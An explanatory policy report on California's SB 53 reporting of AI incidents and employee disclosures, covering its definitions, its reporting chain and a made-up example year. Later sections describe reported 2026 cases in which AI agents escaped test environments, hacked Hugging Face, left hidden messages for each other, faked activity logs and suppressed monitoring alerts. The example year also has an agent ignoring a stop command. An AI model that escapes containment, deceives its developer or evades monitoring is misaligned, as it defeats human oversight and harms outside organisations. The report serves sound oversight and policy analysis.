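# Public Aggregated Reports on AI Incidents and Employee Disclosures: What Policymakers Can Learn from Them

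## What these reports are and why governments want them

On 1 January 2027, two California agencies must give the state their first annual reports on dangers at the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will count critical safety incidents, which those companies must report to it. These are four kinds of serious event, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The Attorney General will count employee disclosures, in which workers warned of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Both reports are aggregated, which means they give totals and summaries instead of reproducing individual filings. The agencies must also anonymize them by removing details that would identify the company or person behind a filing.

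The duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law's opening findings draw on advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which was written at the Governor's request. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, the Attorney General would have published a yearly summary of all incident and whistleblower reports, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law splits the reporting between two offices, and each office's report covers only the filings it has reviewed.

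California's list of required agency reports includes Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, due to the Legislature every January. No report under the law had been found by 4 December 2026.

### Who must report, and what danger the law has in view

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change, so a developer can pass the threshold by doing more work on an older model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar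 year. Large developers have further duties, including regularly sending Cal OES confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

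- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage. Harm that builds up over many small incidents also stays outside, however large the sum. (The part of the law on employees repeats the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", which makes it slightly wider.)

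### Confidential filings, individual records and totals

A government that receives a filing can keep it confidential, publish it as an individual record, or publish only totals from many filings. California keeps the filings confidential and releases totals once a year.

Companies and members of the public file reports through a secure portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. SB 53 also exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and employee reports from the California Public Records Act, under which people can ordinarily demand government documents. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES staff can read the filings, and the agency may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but everyone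 else depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

An incident in July 2026 shows how little that can be. OpenAI found that models it was testing had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. When The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI had not replied either. The public had only the word of an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

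An individual record gives outsiders far more information than a yearly total. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, names both companies and one of the models, describes the breach and explains why it counts as an incident. Readers can check the entry, compare it with others and dispute the classification. But the OECD builds its database mainly from press reports collected by software, as Bommasani and colleagues describe, so an event that no journalist hears of has no entry. Companies can also publish their own records. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts, a step they could not have known to take from a yearly total.

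Readers learn from totals how many filings there were and, if the agency breaks the number down, what kinds. CalMatters (2025) expected the Cal OES report to give some information about how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not about which models pose the threat. A legislator who reads that there were six incidents would not know whether they all happened at one company or at six different ones, unless Cal OES finds a way to show this without revealing the names.

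### From the event to the published total

An event goes through six steps before it is counted in a yearly figure. Several people have to act along the way, and the event can drop out at any step.

1. An event happens. A danger that has not yet produced an event never enters the chain. If a company runs a risky test with poor safeguards and nothing goes wrong, it has no incident to report.
2. Someone notices it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. Against a target with weaker monitoring, the same intrusion might have passed unseen.
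3. Someone judges that it meets the legal definition. The July intrusion fell out here: the state's position was that it did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.
4. Someone files it. A company can know of an event, recognize that it qualifies and still send nothing. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, came close to alleging this when he sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November 2026. He said that the company had also failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents, as Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reported. A court has yet to test that claim. The suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the dozens of incidents may well include none that SB 53 required OpenAI to file.
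5. An agency reviews it. Cal OES must review what frontier developers file, but it only *may* review what members of the public file. Suppose an outside security researcher reports an incident and nobody at the office takes it up. The yearly report covers reviewed incidents, so this one would be missing.
6. The agency publishes a total. SB 53 bars Cal OES from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the details of an unusual incident would expose a weakness that is still open, the office might fold it into a broad category, or leave it out.

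A low total is hard to interpret because the company usually controls the second, third and fourth links. KQED asked how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. At the time of its article, only OpenAI and Anthropic, another large developer, had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. The other companies' silence is weak evidence that nothing happened there. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are in training or evaluation. That change would make companies more likely to notice incidents, but not more likely to file reports on the ones they notice.

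### The evidence dilemma

SB 53's findings give two reasons for incident reports. Authorities should learn of dangers promptly so that they can respond, and the government and the public should have standardized information instead of developers' uneven voluntary reports. A single report can help authorities respond promptly. Yearly totals come too late for that, but they help lawmakers decide what rules to make next.

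Those decisions are hard because of the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. Bommasani and colleagues started from this dilemma, noting that the evidence was already clear for some harms, such as scams and privacy violations, but growing and still unclear for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Experts who looked at the same material in 2025 estimated that large-scale harm was anywhere from a few months to decades away. Almost all the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers belong to the group for which the evidence is disputed.

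A reporting duty seems attractive because it commits the state to little while it collects the evidence for larger decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 on this ground. It adds that risks once hypothetical are now documented, since models have found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Scott Singer, one of its thirteen authors, was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, so this is closer to a restatement by the idea's supporters than to an independent test of it.

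However, reports help with the dilemma only if they arrive before the harm does. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. For those categories, evidence starts to accumulate only after someone has been hurt, so governments that wait for it run the risk described in the dilemma. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer, which can qualify as an incident before anyone is harmed.

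### What the California report recommended

Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on particular legislation, but they recommended adverse event reporting, a practice best known from medicine. In this practice, a government collects mandatory and voluntary reports of harmful or unintended outcomes and looks for patterns.

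They expected regulators to learn of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance, and companies to fix shared weaknesses before these caused expensive accidents. They also expected better coordination between government and industry at modest cost, since a company pays only when something has gone wrong and the agency mostly waits for reports. But because the agency relies on those reports, it sees only what others decide to send.

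Bommasani and colleagues foresaw three difficulties. First, the definition of a reportable event has to be broad enough to cover unexpected events but narrow enough to exclude noise. Second, the agency needs staff and money to investigate. One estimate for CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, put the cost of handling mandatory cyber-incident reports in the billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues thought the benefits likely far exceeded it. Third, companies may under-report. Some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests low compliance even where reporting is compulsory. The researchers therefore expected reporting to work better where reporters want the problem fixed, or where the law gives them a safe harbor, which protects them from penalties for what they report. They also noted that companies cannot report incidents they are not equipped to detect.

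The paper recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, reviewing the reports often, widening the criteria as gaps appear, and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 follows much of this advice. It starts with a narrow set of harms and takes reports from the public as well as from developers. It offers companies that report confidentiality but no safe harbor. It also provides for less later adjustment than the paper recommended. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The paper also focused mainly on harms after a model's release, whereas the July 2026 intrusion began in a company's internal tests.

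### Employees as a second source

If companies control most of the chain, a government needs some way to learn about events that they leave out. The 2025 report treated whistleblower protection, which legally bars punishing people who report wrongdoing, as one such way. It asked whether protection should extend to contractors. It also noted that existing laws tend to protect reports of lawbreaking, but a company can do something plainly risky that violates its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 partly addresses this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

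Employees can report a danger before it causes an incident. This matters most early on, because specialists inside a company can be working on a hazard well before anything happens that management could notice. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job there had been what happens when models become good enough to hack through infrastructure to reach their objectives.

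Employees may also disagree with how their company classifies an event. If the company's lawyers conclude that nobody was hurt and no report is due, an engineer who thinks the event revealed a route to catastrophe can tell the Attorney General. In other cases, the company may keep an event quiet. According to The Blaze, which was relaying reporting by the New York Times, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in April 2023, and executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had reached no customer or partner information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, later alluded to the breach in a podcast, and unnamed insiders described it to the newspaper. SB 53 did not yet exist, and a forum breach would not be a critical safety incident under it, but the case shows that insiders can reveal an event that management wants to keep private.

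This second source also has gaps, some of which it shares with the first. A warning about danger must still concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, and outside firms that evaluate models have no protection against retaliation, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. Fear of exposure may keep others silent, although the state's whistleblower hotline keeps the names of the caller and employer confidential during the initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but the yearly report will cover only those that the Attorney General has reviewed. It will therefore omit warnings made only inside the company or on a podcast.

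## California's yearly report on critical safety incidents

Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, sets the rules for the Cal OES report. It covers what companies must file, how quickly they must file it, and what the office does with the filings. Section 22757.11 defines a critical safety incident in a way that excludes most AI mishaps from the report.

### The four kinds of incident

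Under the full text of the act, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), any of the following is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone without authorization accesses, modifies or copies out the weights of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's outputs.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes, and harm results.
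3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident of the first or third kind needs only one injured person, and the injury need not be serious. Property damage counts only under the second kind, where the threshold is $1 billion. If criminals steal the weights of a powerful model and nobody gets hurt, the company does not have to report the theft.

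The second kind is harder to apply because the act sets a minimum size for the harm risked but doesn't specify whether the actual harm must reach that size. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and three people fall ill. The company could argue that the catastrophe never materialized, while the regulator could argue that it did, on a small scale.

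Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without any harm. The act does not define "deceptive techniques", and the company is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception, so an incident can still qualify if a model deceives its developer during a test of its coding skills.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to consider lowering it, and the recommendations that followed in November include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

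### Deadlines, recipients and the contents of a filing

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Both periods start at discovery, so a company that first notices an incident a year after it happened can still report it on time. The date of discovery is less clear if engineers see odd behavior in March and conclude only in May that it was deception.

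A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for them.

The form that Cal OES provides must cover four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
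- a short and plain statement of what happened;
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

This is a minimum, and Cal OES could ask for more. If it does not, a company can leave out the model's name, the number of people hurt, and how and when it discovered the incident. Without the discovery date, Cal OES cannot tell from the filing whether the company met the deadline. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, so a filing made before the cause is known could remain the final version.

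### From filing to total

The yearly report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the preceding report. Under the codified section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, every company filing should be reviewed, but a report from an injured bystander might not be, since reviewing public reports is optional.

The section sets no deadline for reviews and no standard for what a review involves. An incident a company reports in December could wait until February for review and appear in the following year's report. If the office hired more reviewers, the total in its report could rise in a year when the number of incidents fell. The first report has no preceding one, so its natural starting point is 1 January 2026, when the law took effect.

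Cal OES also has to decide what to count. The report is about incidents, so two filings on the same event should count once, if they are recognized as duplicates. An event that a company reports out of caution should presumably not count if a review finds that it doesn't qualify. The act also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold, but its definition of such an incident mentions only frontier models. Cal OES would have to review these filings, but it is unclear whether they belong in the total.

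A 24-hour notice to another authority does not by itself count toward the total, because Cal OES cannot review a notice it does not receive. It is not entirely clear whether the company must also file with Cal OES. The 15-day duty covers "any critical safety incident", but it is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), that companies report within 15 days unless the threat is imminent, in which case they report to law enforcement within 24 hours. On that reading, the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report.

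The better reading is probably that a company must do both, because the 24-hour rule does not excuse it from filing with Cal OES and the two duties do not conflict. But a company that followed the committee's wording could tell the police about its most dangerous incident and send Cal OES nothing. The section does not require the police to pass the notice on, so the total could omit the incidents that worried people most.

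### What the report leaves out, and who can read it

Cal OES must leave out details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as well as anything that federal or state law prohibits it from including. The office itself decides what to withhold, and the section gives companies no formal procedure for requesting that something be left out.

Cal OES has a looser standard for sharing individual incident reports with other parts of government. It must "strongly consider" the same kinds of risk, but may still send the report. Legislators could therefore learn more from these reports than from the yearly one, if Cal OES shared them. CalMatters noted in 2025 that even these copies may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets.

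Under SB 53, a large developer that redacts its published safety framework must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Cal OES has no matching duty when it leaves information out of its yearly report. If it drops a category, readers may not be able to tell whether incidents were left out or none of that kind happened that year.

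The public cannot fill such gaps with a records request because the filings are exempt. The exemption for incidents covers reports submitted to Cal OES, so its wording does not cover a 24-hour notice to a city police department, although other exemptions might.

The report itself should be public. Section 22757.13 lists only the Legislature and the Governor as recipients, but it requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature under "Section 9795". The parallel clause on the Attorney General's report makes clear that this section is in the Government Code. It requires a state agency that submits such a report to post it on its website as well, according to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). A California Assembly staff analysis gives the same interpretation.

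Under Section 9795, every legislator automatically receives a summary of no more than one page, and gets the full report only by asking for it. Many may read only the summary, so a warning about missing filings would need to be on that page.

The due date for the first report is slightly uncertain. The state's register of agency reports lists it as 1 January 2027, but under section 22757.13 the duty applies "beginning" on that day. The same act uses the firmer "on or before" for the Department of Technology's recommendations. Cal OES could plausibly deliver its first report some weeks into the year without breaking the law.

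### Information that stays outside the report

Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, such as using an unreleased model to write code. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing.

The yearly report covers only incidents, so none of this appears in it. A company could tell Cal OES for four quarters in a row that a model was becoming harder to monitor, and the published total could still be zero. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The provision for forwarding incident reports to the Legislature does not mention the summaries, so legislators have no express way to get them. If an incident happens during internal use, the company must report it separately, and only then can it be counted.

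Developers could also stop reporting incidents to California if Cal OES designates federal rules for them to follow instead. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal rules do not have to require reports to California. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rules complies with section 22757.13 by meeting them, and violates SB 53 if it does not. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

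If several large companies switched to such a channel, the California total would fall even if incidents became more common. That is a distant prospect for now. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents in September 2026. But Cal OES would not have to wait for Congress, because a guidance document would be enough.

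### How the bill changed

In July 2025, the bill still had companies report incidents to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed a single yearly summary that would have covered "all" reports, whether or not they had been reviewed.

The July bill's definition was wider than the final act's in three of its four parts. It counted any unauthorized access to model weights, whether or not someone was hurt. It counted loss of control that caused any financial loss or property damage. It also counted deception that did not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. However, the final act broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

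The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill by September to address its opponents' concerns. They moved incident reports to Cal OES and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version also required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, but the final act has them send confidential summaries to the state instead.

The move to Cal OES separated the office that receives incident reports from the one that can sue over them. Companies may report more readily to an agency that cannot penalize them, although Cal OES can still forward a report to the Attorney General. The drawback is that nobody will see incident reports and employee warnings side by side unless the two offices compare their records.

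### What Cal OES has built so far

Cal OES had opened its filing portal by May 2026 and runs it through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Large developers can also submit their internal-use summaries there. The portal's web page gives no figures.

The method Cal OES will use to sort incoming incident reports was still under discussion in November 2026. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES.

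No count of filings had turned up by 4 December 2026. In August, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* web page had nothing on AI incidents, and the state's register had no filed report. The California Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* (2026) directs readers to that register, so the web page and the register are the two places to check in January.

The closest thing to a figure is a Cal OES official's statement, at a legislative hearing on 10 August, that the July intrusion was not reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She also called it "no secret" that no frontier company met the incident-reporting thresholds when the law passed.

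These remarks suggest that the first total could well be zero or close to it. That would seem odd given the "80 known incidents" that Bonta mentioned when he sued OpenAI in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### An invented year with six filings

An example shows how much the report could contain, and how much of that could disappear. Suppose Cal OES receives these filings in one year:

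1. In March, a developer reports that a model doing routine coding inside the company falsified the logs that its monitoring software reads.
2. In May, a second developer reports much the same behavior, also in internal use.
3. In June, a third developer reports that an agent running a customer's warehouse robots ignored a stop command and injured a worker.
4. Also in June, the worker's union reports the same accident. Cal OES reviews the report and matches it to the third filing.
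5. In September, a developer reports that thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient died.
6. In December, an outside researcher reports that a model has been deceiving its developer. Nobody at Cal OES takes up the report.

If both cases of falsified logs demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, the six filings count as four incidents, because two describe the same accident and one goes unreviewed. The table below gives about as much detail as the statute would allow in a report of totals and summaries. A dagger marks each cell that the exclusions might remove.

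| Kind of incident | Incidents reviewed | January–June | July–December | In internal use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, with death or injury | 1† | 0 | 1† | 0 | Thieves used a copied model to shut down a hospital's computers† |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | An agent running warehouse robots ignored a stop command |
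| Deception of the developer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2† | Models falsified the logs that monitoring software reads† |
| All incidents | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2† | |

Cal OES could add a line stating that it received six filings, four from developers and two from the public, and reviewed five. The statute doesn't prohibit this, and readers would at least learn that one report was still unreviewed.

The weights row is the most likely to be withheld. If the weakness that let the thieves in is still open, publishing the theft could endanger the developer's cybersecurity. If they worked for a foreign government, national security might be another reason to withhold it. But removing the "1" alone would not hide it, because a reader could subtract the other rows from the total of four. Cal OES would have to blank a second figure as well, or merge the row with another.

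Describing the two deceptions could teach others how to defeat similar monitoring. A developer might also claim that how it uses an unreleased model is a trade secret, which could keep the internal-use figures out of the report. That claim looks weak for a "2" with no company named, since the statute bars only information that *would* compromise a secret. The report must also be anonymized, and the warehouse description could identify the company if local newspapers covered the accident.

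If Cal OES removed every marked cell, legislators would still learn that two models had deceived their developers, but not that both cases happened inside the companies. They would want to know that when deciding whether to regulate models before release. The statute sets no minimum level of detail, so even a single sentence saying that the office had reviewed four incidents would arguably comply.

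## The 2026 AI agent intrusions: would they be counted?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organizations' computer systems. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites.) These intrusions are a good test of SB 53's definition because the public knows a fair amount about them. Most likely none will appear in California's first yearly total, although there is a reasonable case for including the attack on Hugging Face.

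### Three cases and the harm they did

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, during an internal test of hacking skill. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, quotes Politico's count of 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July. The agents obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and entered part of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for the answers to their test. They also got into accounts on several other online services. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. No physical injuries are known.

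After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic searched its own past cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents, in each of which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's infrastructure. The models had reached the open internet through a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic published an account on 30 July.

The third case concerns the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It happened in June and became public in September. In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The known harm is a loss of confidentiality.

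### The three kinds of incident that require harm

The table compares each case with the four kinds of critical safety incident. It treats the models involved as frontier models, which seems a safe assumption for companies of this size.

| Case | Access to weights, with death or injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Loss of control, with death or injury | Deception of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
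| Hugging Face | Both elements missing | Autonomous cyberattack, but far too little damage | Control lost, injury missing | Disputed |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Both elements missing | Too little damage | Loss of control arguable, injury missing | No known deception |
| Medicare portal | Both elements missing | Too little damage | Loss of control likely, injury missing | Unknown |

The first kind is easy to rule out, because the agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers and there is no sign in any of the three cases that a model took a frontier model's weights. The complaint alleges that, in another event, a swarm of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Even if that access had extended to the weights of an unreleased model, OpenAI would not have had to report it under this heading unless somebody was hurt.

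Under the second kind, the agents' conduct in July fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. (Anthropic could argue that its models did not evade its control, because the faulty environment let them out.) The difficulty is the amount of damage, since nothing public suggests it came anywhere near $1 billion. A lenient reader could say that a catastrophic risk materialized on a small scale and harmed Hugging Face. Cal OES has apparently not read the law that way, since it did not treat the July attack as reportable.

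The third kind comes closest of the three, because OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents and only the required injury is missing. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, financial loss or property damage would have been enough, so the cost of dealing with the breach would probably have made the attack reportable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the late amendments as a limit to incidents "that actually result in harm", but did not mention that they also excluded harm to property and finances, the kind Hugging Face suffered.

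### Deceiving the developer

The fourth kind requires no harm, so it gives the July attack the best chance of being counted. The outcome depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself, whether the exception for evaluations applies, and whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer relies on logs to see what its agents are doing, so faking them looks like deception aimed at its monitoring. Much of what the agents did, though, did not deceive OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet subverted a control but was not obviously deceptive, and using stolen credentials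 deceived Hugging Face.

It is harder to tell whether the exception for evaluations applies. The statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack. The models "were told to hack", as KQED put it, but nobody told them to leave the test environment. On this reading, the exception does not apply. Press accounts described the exception more broadly: KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

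OpenAI could reply that the distinction is artificial. It had deliberately switched off the filters that stop its models from attacking computers, and skilled hackers cover their tracks, so a realistic hacking test might be expected to elicit false logs. This argument has some force, but it would extend the exception to almost any test of a dangerous skill. An episode from April shows why the line is hard to draw. According to KQED, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off computer system and get a message out. Mythos did that, then built a route to the wider internet that nobody had asked for. The researcher had elicited the escape and the message, but it is much less clear whether the request also elicited the internet route.

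The last element is a material increase in catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would have difficulty denying to Cal OES. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A company could still argue that cheating on a test reveals little about mass casualties, since the agents had a narrow goal and injured nobody.

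The July attack plausibly met the fourth definition, though the purpose of the test is the weakest point in the case for counting it. Anthropic's breaches do not seem to qualify, because the models got out through a mistake in the setup and are not known to have deceived the company. Too little is public about the Medicare case to judge it.

A later discovery may fit better than any of the three. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents actually did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. Cal OES would still have to decide whether suppressing an alert is a deceptive technique, and how much it adds to catastrophic risk.

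This fourth category is easy to overlook. KQED and CalMatters both summarized the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. Even the Assembly's background paper described reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

### The state's position, and whether anyone filed

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the July attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The METR findings came out later that month, so he may not have considered the falsified logs. The office did not publicly change its position afterwards. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't address the deception clause.

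Mission Local concluded that the law also failed to cover the breaches at Anthropic, similar ones at Meta, and a May incident in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. CalMatters said that advocates of stricter rules wanted to lower the reporting threshold to cover events like these.

No filing about any of these events has become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, since filings are confidential and a cautious company might have filed as a precaution. Such a filing would probably not raise the total, though.

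State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier, vetoed bill, would have covered the attack "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", and that critics who had dismissed its concerns as science fiction were wrong. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress at the time, he had reasons to defend it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that he also wrote, with two legislators from New York and Illinois, that "much of our digital infrastructure" is at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep models from going rogue.

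Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review the law requires doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to change the definition on its own initiative.

### Eighty losses of control

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta said in a statement that the July attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A reader could easily take this to mean 80 similar hacks.

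The California Attorney General's filing, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is worded more carefully. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Each case is therefore one loss of control in a test, as OpenAI counted it. The allegation does not specify a minimum level of harm or require an outside victim. IBTimes UK noted that OpenAI had reported these cases itself and that they should not be read as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that affected nobody.

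NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. It emerged during an investigation in which the state had subpoenaed the company. The California Attorney General says OpenAI still refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It handed over public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Without the details, nobody outside OpenAI can sort the 80 incidents into SB 53's four categories.

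Still, the likely statutory total is zero, or perhaps one if Cal OES were to accept that the July attack involved deception. Most of the gap between that and 80 comes from the definition. Suppose that N events interest policymakers, that a share q of them meets the legal definition, and that companies report a share r of those that do (the reporting rate). If Cal OES reviews every filing and agrees with it, then

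published total = N × q × r.

If only the July attack qualifies out of N = 80 events, q is 1/80, or 1.25 percent, and perfect reporting would produce a total of 1. If nothing qualifies, the total is 0 no matter how honest the companies are. Bigger fines or better protection for whistleblowers can raise r, but only a wider definition can raise q and allow any of the other 79 events to be counted.

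Incidents can be under-reported in this way without anyone breaking the law. A published zero would not show, when compared with Bonta's 80, that OpenAI hid 80 critical safety incidents from Cal OES. Nor would it show that companies had their agents under control, which would be the worse misreading.

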